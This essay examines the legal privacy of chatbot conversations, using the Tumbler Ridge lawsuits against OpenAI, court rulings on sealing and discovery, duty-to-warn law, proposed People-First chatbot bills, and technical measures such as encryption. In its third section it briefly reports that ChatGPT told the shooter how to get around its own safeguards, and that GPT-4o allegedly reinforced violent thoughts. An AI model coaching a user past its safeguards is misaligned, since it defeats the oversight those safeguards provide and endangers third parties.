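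Sam Altman wrote to the community in April 2026 that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted law enforcement. Families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco the following week, alleging that OpenAI was negligent and that GPT-4o was a defective product that reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them. By September the families had filed 30 more, and OpenAI faced over 50 consumer-harm lawsuits in total, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). The province of British Columbia also sued.

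OpenAI asked a U.S. court to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. It argued that courts in British Columbia should hear them because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, schools and mental health care (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also denied having any legal duty to warn the police.

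OpenAI relied on the chats in its own defence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting them selectively. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Mother Jones, a US magazine, had reported that ChatGPT also told her how to get around its safeguards.

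The 1,800 refusals are hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts ChatGPT answered and what it wrote in response. They could help the families, since they suggest that OpenAI's software detected a problem 1,800 times. But an automatic refusal doesn't prove that any employee knew about the problem. The families could use the log to show when the warning signs appeared, but they would also need internal records to show who read them.

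### Why the judge refused to seal the chats

OpenAI had asked the court to keep the conversations in the case sealed. On 3 December 2026, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, with narrow redactions. To keep court records sealed, OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual access to them. The table lists the judge's answers, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

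| Reason for secrecy | Who raised it | Judge Corley's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The court should seal all the logs | OpenAI | Too broad, particularly as the media had already reported many of the conversations |
| The police investigation is still open | OpenAI | Neither the Royal Canadian Mounted Police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it |
| British Columbia's privacy law applies | OpenAI | The company's reference to the law was vague, and no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month |
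| The Stored Communications Act forbids disclosure | OpenAI | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT |
| Some chats may contain sexual content involving a minor | Plaintiffs | Rejected, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case |
| Some chats contain advice about weapons or explosives | Plaintiffs | Accepted, and the two sides must propose a narrow way to seal this material |

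IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that the judge allowed limited redactions about living people.

The ruling supports the complaint that secrecy can serve the company more than the user. OpenAI wanted the conversations sealed and cited a provincial privacy law, but the province itself wanted them public. Still, a company can be right to protect a user's privacy even if its motive is selfish.

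Corley's reasoning also fits this case better than it would fit most crisis conversations. Van Rootselaar is dead, journalists had already published parts of her chats, and no one claimed a privacy interest on her behalf. A living user could object and describe the harm publication would do to her. Corley was also deciding what the public could see, not whether lawyers in a case should have access.

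### Does the Stored Communications Act cover ChatGPT?

Corley held only that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, so the company could try again with a better argument in another case.

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986 for services that let people send messages to each other, such as email, and services that store or process data for customers. ChatGPT fits neither description neatly. Its users mostly write to the service itself, not through it to another person. ChatGPT does process what they type, but the Act protects data held by a processing service only if the provider has no authority to access it for purposes other than storage or processing.

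Because of that condition, a user's training settings could affect whether a litigant can get her chats. If the settings let OpenAI train on them, a court might decide that the company has access for its own purposes and that the Act therefore doesn't protect her chats. Someone who had opted out would have a better argument, although OpenAI also reserves the right to read chats for other reasons, such as investigating abuse.

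In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning against Snap and Meta, holding that they fell outside the Act because they used customers' content for their own business purposes. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) urged the court to rule that the Act still protects communications that a business can access for legitimate purposes.

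| Who wants the chat from OpenAI | If the Act applies | If the Act does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Usually need a warrant for the content | Must still respect the Fourth Amendment, whose reach is unsettled |
| The other side in a civil lawsuit | Cannot generally get the content from OpenAI with a subpoena, but can ask the user for it | Can subpoena OpenAI, subject to the judge's limits |
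| Police, when OpenAI contacts them first | OpenAI may disclose it in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury | The Act sets no limit, but other privacy laws may |

In a custody dispute, the Act would stop a husband's lawyer from getting his wife's chats from OpenAI without her knowledge, but the lawyer could still ask the court to make her hand them over.

### Warrants and the Fourth Amendment

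To get a warrant, investigators give a judge a sworn statement setting out probable cause. The warrant must identify the place to search, such as an account, and describe what the police may seize. The company then supplies the data and investigators look through it. If the warrant isn't limited by date or subject, an officer looking for evidence of fraud may also read about the user's suicidal thoughts.

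The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but no Supreme Court decision establishes that police need a warrant to get chatbot conversations from a company. In the 1970s the Court held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank. On that view, a user who types a confession into ChatGPT has given it to OpenAI. Judge Stein reasoned similarly in the copyright case. According to the National Law Review, he said that users had "voluntarily submitted" their communications. However, he was deciding a discovery dispute, not the limits of a police search.

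Later decisions favour the user. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider. In 2018 the Supreme Court required one for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, even though the phone company holds them. Chats resemble emails in what they reveal, but the company's own system receives and uses the information, as with bank records. A court could reasonably rule either way, although it would be strange to protect phone location records but not what a user wrote about why she wanted to die.

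Police often avoid the question of access to chat records by asking to search the phone. Most people consent, Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. In 2025 Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, let police search his phone after someone damaged 17 cars. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether there was any way "they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty.

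OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, but 80 accounts would be about one in 11 million of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2026. The copyright case has exposed far more people's conversations to outside readers, though their names were removed and no criminal charges are expected.

### When the company calls the police

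In May 2026 the FBI told police in Florida that OpenAI had contacted it about a user, later identified as Darren Zhou. According to a police affidavit reported by Waldvogel and De Vynck, he had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, and had also said he planned to harm himself. Police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He was charged with stalking and making electronic threats, pleaded guilty, and received eight years' probation.

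In another case, OpenAI reported a man in Brazil who had told the chatbot that he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. Brazilian authorities arrested him.

OpenAI says it notifies the police when staff who review a flagged chat find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A user who threatens only herself would not meet that standard, but both of these men had reportedly talked about their own deaths as well as someone else's. OpenAI will not say how many users it has reported, so outsiders can't tell how often it is wrong.

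Therapists have faced the choice between confidentiality and disclosure for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her later that year.

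In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by a victim's parents, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some states permit a warning but don't require one.

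OpenAI told the court in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it does not have a therapist's special duty to warn. Even a California therapist might not have been liable for failing to warn anyone in June 2025 if Van Rootselaar had described gun violence without threatening an identifiable person. The families argue that OpenAI's staff had reviewed her chats and recognised the danger. OpenAI also denies any duty to warn over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

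There are good reasons not to treat OpenAI exactly like a therapist. A therapist has a few dozen patients and can ask them what they mean, while OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly users. Suppose 90 of them are planning an attack, and OpenAI's software and reviewers catch all 90 but also wrongly report one in 100,000 of the others. The police would receive about 9,000 mistaken reports a week, and 99% of all reports would be wrong. Some of those mistakes would send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis.

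A legal duty to report threats might lead companies to report anything doubtful, or to stop looking for threats to avoid learning of any. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, told NPR that mandatory reporting laws are needed. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, worries that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

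Altman has compared talking to an AI with talking to a doctor, but OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty to warn, which makes its case for confidentiality harder to accept. The two positions are compatible, because a privilege could help users even if OpenAI owed no duty to anyone else. However, Robbins argues that the law allows professionals to keep secrets partly because they also accept duties. He also says that AI cannot intervene as a therapist can, but this is less convincing now that OpenAI has staff who review chats and report some users to the FBI.

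### How often chats reach court

Waldvogel and De Vynck, reporting for The Washington Post in August 2026, found 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is probably much higher, because the reporters relied on public records and local news, and neither police nor civil litigants have to present everything they obtain. The count also can't show what share of the cases involved mental health.

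One of the 12 involves a party's private conversations during a mental health lawsuit. A teenager identified as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, claiming their apps had caused years of social media addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history and put parts of it in the public record. In one chat, written when he was about 14, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement.

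R.K.C. settled with three of the companies by late July 2026 and dropped the case against Meta, partly because of concerns that he might not cope with a long trial. One of his lawyers said the logs had "no bearing" on how the case was resolved, though the lawyer would have reason to play them down.

The companies had a fair argument for seeing some of his chats. If a plaintiff says that social media made him depressed, defendants should be able to look for other causes, and many states would lift the therapist privilege for the same reason. The argument for letting the public read a boy's question about his father is weaker. A judge could have sealed the relevant chats and still let the defence experts use them.

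Chats can also expose dishonesty. In a Michigan case, a tyre salesman accused of taking customers from his former employer had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. His lawyer had volunteered a complete search of his devices. In August 2026 the judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information, and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees. A general privilege for chatbot conversations might have kept this exchange hidden, but a privilege limited to emotional support would not have.

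### The reply: serious cases do not require open access

Supporters of confidentiality can accept that the Raine and Tumbler Ridge logs matter and still oppose easy access to other users' logs. In these cases, a court needs the conversations of one known person, for a reason that someone can explain to a judge. Finding out what ChatGPT told Adam Raine does not require reading other people's conversations about their depression.

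These cases also do not justify keeping every chat indefinitely. Raine's conversations were on his phone, and OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's first account after reviewing it. A company could preserve the chats of users who have died or whom it has banned for threatening violence, and still delete other users' chats on request. The company would sometimes lose evidence this way, particularly if a user deleted her chats long before her family thought of suing.

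The reply is weaker when a family wants to prove that a company knew about a pattern. If OpenAI calls a harmful conversation a rare failure, the family may need to know how often ChatGPT responded to other users the same way. The company's internal tests and complaint records might be enough. If they weren't, a neutral expert could examine a sample of other users' chats and report the results without giving the text to either side.

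Easy access also changes what investigators look for. Police have used warrants to make Google identify everyone who searched for an address before a fatal fire there. They could similarly ask a chatbot company to identify everyone who described a certain fantasy or grievance, most of whom would have committed no crime. In *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted that police and private litigants would start seeking chat histories "for all sorts of purposes", as they already do with search histories.

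Robbins agrees with more of this than his essay's title suggests, but he disagrees with supporters of a privilege about people like the woman in the custody dispute. If she had told a therapist that she wanted to die, her husband's lawyer might have had no right to ask about it. He can ask because she couldn't afford a therapist and told ChatGPT instead. Robbins argues that the gap is in mental health services, not in the law of evidence. He may be right, but that doesn't help her when the lawyer asks for the chat. A judge could limit her exposure by reading the chat privately first and releasing only what bears on the children's safety, but she would still have less protection than a patient who could pay for therapy.

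## Rules that treat each use of the conversations separately

The husband's lawyer in the custody dispute, a police officer, a clinician checking how ChatGPT answers suicidal users, and an engineer choosing training data might all want the same conversation. Giving it to all of them or to none ignores how much their purposes differ.

Safety testing, in which the clinician runs the conversation through a new model and scores the reply, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Training is much harder to reverse, but a company can usually ask for consent or find other examples. A mother who believes a chatbot encouraged her son's suicide may have no evidence except the one conversation that would prove it. Police access can lead to an arrest, which is a good reason to involve a judge first. Someone could therefore consistently accept safety testing without consent, training only with consent,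 a court order for one relevant chat, and a warrant for the police.

A practical weakness of this position is that all four uses draw on the same stored text, so a chat kept for a copyright case is also available to the police. A company's promise about how it will use a chat protects the user only if the company keeps that promise and courts respect it.

### Opt-in training and the People-First bills

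*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law for state legislatures, written on behalf of EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. It would ban companies from training on the chats of users under 18 and require "affirmative consent" from adults. Companies would have to ask in a separate, plainly worded notice, and refusing could take no more steps than agreeing. Accepting general terms of use would not count as consent. Companies could not charge more or provide worse service to people who refused.

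The model bill covers all chats, so a company would not have to scan for crises to work out whose consent it needs. It also would not have to ask again after a crisis, so consent that a user gave while planning a holiday would apparently cover a later chat in which she describes wanting to die.

The bill's definition of training excludes both testing for risks to users and "adjustments or modifications to address identified risks". A company that found its chatbot reinforcing delusions could therefore fine-tune the model on real conversations to fix the problem without asking the adults who wrote them. This exception allows the use with the strongest justification, but it is broad. The company would decide what counts as a risk, and it could immediately use the adjusted model for unrelated purposes such as customer service. A legislature could narrow the exception by requiring the company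 to record the risk, show that donated or invented conversations were not enough, and delete the training copy afterwards.

The model bill would require the government to get a wiretap warrant for access to the conversations. Investigators must normally show that ordinary methods have failed, look unlikely to work or would be too dangerous, and must limit how much unrelated material they collect. That would help a fraud suspect who had also written about suicide. Winters and colleagues say in their summary that the bill stops companies from giving police access without the proper warrant, but the clause restricts only what a government can compel. OpenAI could still call the FBI about a threat, and police could still search a user's phone.

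The clause may also make the bill harder to enforce. A state attorney general who sued a chatbot company would be a government entity, and judges don't issue wiretap warrants for civil cases. Under a literal reading, the attorney general would have to rely on users to hand over their own logs, which the bill would let them download at any time. The bill doesn't clearly limit private litigants, so the husband's lawyer could still ask for the wife's chats.

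New Jersey has a version of the bill, A5607. Its sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and an Assembly committee advanced it two weeks later after a lawyer from EPIC testified in support. The vote was 5–1–1, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). In mid-November the bill was before the Appropriations Committee and still needed to pass the full Assembly and the Senate and get the governor's signature.

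The New Jersey bill generally limits retention of chat logs to two years, while the model bill allows five. But the New Jersey bill is weaker for someone whose only injury is distress. The model bill treats a privacy violation as an injury in itself and lets a court award at least $5,000 per violation. Giella reports that users in New Jersey could sue for actual damages and legal costs, with separate civil penalties of $5,000 per violation.

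Elsewhere, Gluck and Fryc list Michigan's SB 760 as having passed one chamber with restrictions on training and limits on collecting or sharing data.

### Federal bills

Two House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, introduced a federal version in July 2026, as reported in MLex's *US House Democrats Foushee, Casar introduce 'People-First Chatbot Act'* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) has the same basic consent rule for training and the same kind of warrant requirement. It adds a right to have chats deleted on request and would let users seek up to $10,000 per privacy violation.

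The federal bill's five-year retention limit has an exception for records the law requires a company to keep, but its right of deletion does not. If a user asked OpenAI to delete a chat under a litigation hold, a judge would have to decide which duty took priority.

Both the model bill and the federal bill would bar companies from telling users that their chats are confidential. This might correct the mistaken belief that HIPAA protects users. It could also stop a company from truthfully advertising that only the user can read their conversations with its chatbot, so legislators may want an exception for such claims.

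Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act, introduced in November 2025, would impose privacy and security duties similar to HIPAA's on companies that hold health information outside HIPAA, such as makers of health apps and wearable devices. These duties could restrict training on conversations and selling them, but HIPAA allows disclosure under a court order, so the bill would do more to protect a crisis conversation from advertisers than from a judge. Both federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

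### What happened to ChatGPT Health's promise

A company can also set aside a space for health conversations and promise not to train on them, as OpenAI did in January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) described a separate section of ChatGPT with its own memory and extra encryption, where people could connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI would not train its foundation models, the large models behind ChatGPT, on any conversation there. If someone began a health conversation elsewhere, ChatGPT would suggest moving it.

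OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July announcement of a wider US release, reports that more than 70% of health-related conversations among testers with access took place outside the space. Many of these were probably about food or exercise, so the figure may not hold for crises. Still, any rule that depends on people sorting their own disclosures, including a "protected" mode for court privilege, could miss many of them.

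OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. It promised not to train on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's training setting. That setting applied to other health conversations.

Four months later, OpenAI narrowed the promise again. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out training foundation models on the synced records themselves, but it allows training on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings. So if the woman who deleted her chat had discussed her psychiatric medication that night, with her records connected, OpenAI could have trained on the conversation unless she had opted out.

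Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed to this weakness in January. He said in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that each company sets its own rules for health data because the United States has no general privacy law. But OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the information may fall under Washington's and Nevada's health data laws, so users in those states might be able to challenge training that relies on a default setting.

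None of the versions offered much protection from courts. The current notice allows OpenAI to disclose personal data when the law requires it, when OpenAI believes in good faith that the law requires it, or to protect users or the public. In an earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI told users that HIPAA does not apply to the product. Connecting medical records may even increase a patient's exposure, because OpenAI then holds a second copy of her clinic's records, and that copy isn't covered by HIPAA's requirement of notice or a protective order when a lawyer sends a subpoena. If she disconnects the account, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays until she deletes that conversation.

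### A privilege that a judge can lift

A qualified privilege would protect a chat by default but let a judge order its disclosure for a strong enough reason. Many US courts treat journalists' sources this way. A litigant who wants a source's name typically has to show that the name is highly relevant, that it isn't available elsewhere, and that the need for it outweighs the harm of disclosing it.

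In the custody dispute, the husband would have to say what he expected to find in his wife's chats and why her medical records or a court-appointed evaluator could not provide it. A judge might release a passage about hurting the children but withhold one in which she said only that she wanted to die. Giving judges this discretion is more flexible than Gilman's fixed exceptions for crimes and dangerous users, but it creates the same uncertainty that led the Supreme Court to reject a balancing test for therapists. Legislators could reduce that uncertainty by listing the few grounds on which a judge may lift the privilege.

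*AI Privilege*, a short paper from the think tank International Center for Law & Economics, discusses the company's role. The privilege would presumably belong to the user, but she may not know that someone has asked OpenAI for her chats. A law could require the company to withhold the chats until she has had a chance to object, without letting the company invoke the privilege to hide its own chatbot's failures.

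The paper also argues that it is hard to keep chats from a court while the company reads them for training or advertising. A credible privilege might therefore have to cover only conversations that the company cannot use, or is legally forbidden to use, for those purposes. A user's training setting would then matter in court, and people might be discouraged from donating conversations that could improve chatbots. Legislators could avoid this by stating that a user who donates a chat for safety research does not give up the privilege.

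### Storing less text, or storing it where the company cannot read it

Deleting conversations quickly is the simplest technical measure. If someone has one conversation a day, a company that deletes each one after 30 days holds about 30 at any time. It could hold about 730 under New Jersey's proposed two-year limit and about 1,825 under the model bill's five-year limit. Either limit would do little for someone whose divorce begins a month after her crisis, because the company could still have her conversations from that time.

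End-to-end encryption is harder to apply to a chatbot than to messages between friends. Friends can keep the keys on their phones, so the company carrying their messages sees only scrambled text. A chatbot company's own model receives the messages and has to process them as readable text. The company could encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user holds, but it would still have access to each message while the model replied.

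Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The user's device first checks a signed statement from the server's chip about what software is running, then encrypts the message so that only a sealed area of the chip can decrypt it. The model runs inside that area and sends back an encrypted reply. If the software keeps no copy and the hardware works as intended, the company's staff never see the message or the reply.

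| Method | Who can still read the text | What a court could still compel |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after hours or days | The company until it deletes the chat; anyone with a saved copy | Whatever remains. A judge can also order the company to stop deleting |
| Model and storage both on the user's device | Anyone who can unlock the device | A copy from the user, or a search of the device. The company has no text to produce |
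| Saved history encrypted with the user's key | The user, and the company's systems while they process a message | Scrambled text and account details from the company; a readable copy from the user |
| Confidential computing with no readable copy kept | The user, and anyone who receives text sent outside the sealed area | Account details and any text that left the sealed area; a copy from the user |

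The International Center for Law & Economics notes that text can leave a protected system for long-term memory, outside tools, account history or human safety review. Each leaves the company with records it may have to hand over. Even without the text, account details can reveal a lot in a small case. A record that a woman used a therapy chatbot every night at 2am might interest her husband's lawyer.

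A company could later weaken these protections, for business reasons or under government pressure. US law is unsettled on how far a court could force it to do so. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

Users may also get a worse chatbot, because a phone can run only a much smaller model than a data centre can. A small model may miss signs of a crisis that a larger one would detect. Differential privacy does not require a smaller model, but it protects only against leaks from a trained model and leaves the log as readable as before.

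### What judges could do differently

Judges can expose fewer people without a new privilege or new technology. In a case like the Times's, a court could order the company to search chats due for deletion and keep only those that contain passages from the publishers' articles, plus a small random sample of the rest to check for missed matches. Wang ordered OpenAI to keep everything only after failing to get a clear answer about less sweeping options, so a narrow hold requires a company to explain early what its systems can do.

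The right size for a sample depends on the question. To estimate how often ChatGPT recites articles, the publishers need enough examples of something very rare:

margin of error, as a share of the estimate ≈ 1.96 ÷ √(number of matching conversations)

At the publishers' lowest estimate of relevance, 20 million conversations contain 200 matches, giving a margin of error of about 14%. A sample of 2 million would contain only 20, and the margin would grow to 44%. The publishers had a reasonable statistical case for a large sample on that question.

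The lawyers did not need all 20 million conversations to find out how often people use ChatGPT for news. If 5% of the conversations involve news, a random sample of 10,000 would measure that share to within about 0.4 percentage points. By the earlier estimate, the sample would contain about five crisis conversations, compared with 10,000 in the full set. A neutral expert could search the full set for conversations in which ChatGPT recited articles, and give the lawyers only those conversations and the small sample.

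Courts could also have a company filter out crisis conversations before producing a sample. Suppose its detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 10,000 of 20 million conversations involved a crisis, the filter would remove 9,900 of those and about 200,000 others. The other side would lose about 1% of the sample, which would rarely change a result, and the company could report how many conversations it had removed. But in a lawsuit about how a chatbot treats suicidal users, the filter would remove the conversations needed as evidence.

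When someone requests one person's chats, the company can tell that person in time to object. Notice works less well for 20 million conversations that the company has disconnected from their accounts, because it may no longer know whom to tell. A judge could instead appoint a lawyer to represent the users as a group. In criminal investigations, a judge may delay notice if it would let a suspect destroy evidence.

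A neutral reviewer, sometimes called a special master, can read disputed chats and release only the relevant parts. Hiring a reviewer costs money and means one more stranger reads about someone's suicidal thoughts, but in a custody case that is usually better than having the other parent's lawyer read the chats first.

Judges can already take all of these steps but, as Stein's ruling showed, they don't have to. Making any of them compulsory for mental health conversations would require a statute or a change to court rules.

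### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Training | Safety testing | Civil discovery | Police access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model People-First bill | Adults must opt in; under-18s excluded; exception for fixing safety risks | No consent needed from adults | No clear limit | Wiretap warrant to compel the company |
| ChatGPT Health, November 2026 terms | Synced records excluded; conversations depend on settings | No specific limit | OpenAI discloses what the law requires | Same, and OpenAI may also disclose to protect safety |
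| Duties like HIPAA's for apps | Patient's authorisation for most identifiable text | Probably allowed as a check on quality | Notice or a protective order for most subpoenas without a court order | Warrant, grand jury subpoena and some other routes |
| Qualified privilege | No direct effect | No direct effect | Judge must find a strong reason | Limits use as evidence more than searches |
| Short retention | Only before deletion | Only before deletion | Only surviving chats; a hold can suspend deletion | Only surviving chats |
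| Storage or processing the company cannot read | Only chats the user donates | Donated or invented chats | Mostly from the user | Mostly from the user's device |
| Changes to discovery | No effect | No effect | Fewer chats and fewer readers | Little effect |

The consent bill and the privilege would complement each other, because the bill mostly restricts the company and the privilege mostly restricts litigants. Deleting conversations quickly, or storing them in a form the company cannot read, limits all four uses at once. Either approach therefore lacks the main advantage of separate rules, which is that a beneficial use can continue while a harmful one stops.

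### If the company cannot read the chat, who notices the crisis?

California's SB 243 requires companies to have protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Detecting a crisis does not require an employee to read about it, so these protocols can be compatible with encryption.

A classifier could run on the woman's phone or inside the sealed area with the model. It could make the chatbot respond more carefully and show her a crisis line without telling OpenAI anything. If she had chosen a trusted contact in advance, her phone could send the alert. The classifier could also add one to an anonymous count of crisis referrals, the kind of figure SB 243 will require companies to report.

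The company would lose the ability to learn from failures. If the classifier missed her crisis, nobody at OpenAI would see the conversation and fix the classifier. Simulated users and donated chats could reveal some of these errors, though probably not the unusual ones. The company could ask her a week later whether she wanted to share the conversation, which would still be on her phone if she had kept it.

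Threats to other people are a harder case. OpenAI staff could not have reviewed Van Rootselaar's account or reported Zhou to the FBI if they had been unable to read the chats. A company could design the sealed system to release a conversation when its classifier finds a credible threat to someone else. But the company could later change the threshold in the software, and a government could press for a lower one. Every false alarm would also break the promise of privacy to someone who had threatened nobody.

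Rules could reasonably treat threats of self-harm differently from threats to others. A user who threatens only herself can get an immediate response, a hotline number and an alert to someone she chose, all without a company employee reading her words. None of these measures protects a potential victim who has never used the chatbot, so the case for human review is much stronger when a user threatens someone else.

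### If the company deletes the chat, what can a family prove?

Adam Raine's parents sued about four months after he died. If OpenAI had deleted every chat within a week, and he had kept none on his phone, they might never have learned what ChatGPT wrote to him. Quick deletion keeps strangers from reading users' chats, but it also shields a company by destroying evidence of its product's failures. The duty to preserve evidence is of limited help, because it begins only when the company should expect a lawsuit, and a company may not know that a user has died.

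The People-First bills would let users download their chats, but the model bill doesn't provide for a user's death. A legislature could give that right to the person who administers the estate, or companies could let users name someone to receive their chats. Many people would not want their parents or spouse to read everything they had told a chatbot, so it matters who gets access by default. A narrower rule could give the family only the conversations from the weeks before the death, after a neutral reviewer had removed unrelated secrets.

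If the user's device holds the only readable copy, the company may accuse the family of altering it. The company could avoid this dispute by keeping a digital fingerprint of each conversation, a code calculated from the text and a random secret saved with the user's copy. Changing one word would produce a different code, but nobody could reconstruct the conversation from the code. A court could then check a transcript without the company storing the words. The fingerprint could not restore a conversation the user had erased.

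For those cases, a company would have to keep a sealed copy for some period after deletion. Two years would match the deadline for wrongful death suits in many states, including California and New Jersey. But if companies sealed only the chats their software flagged as crises, they would keep the most sensitive conversations longest, even though users had tried to delete them. The husband's lawyer could also ask for the copies, unless the law let courts open them only for claims about what the chatbot had done.
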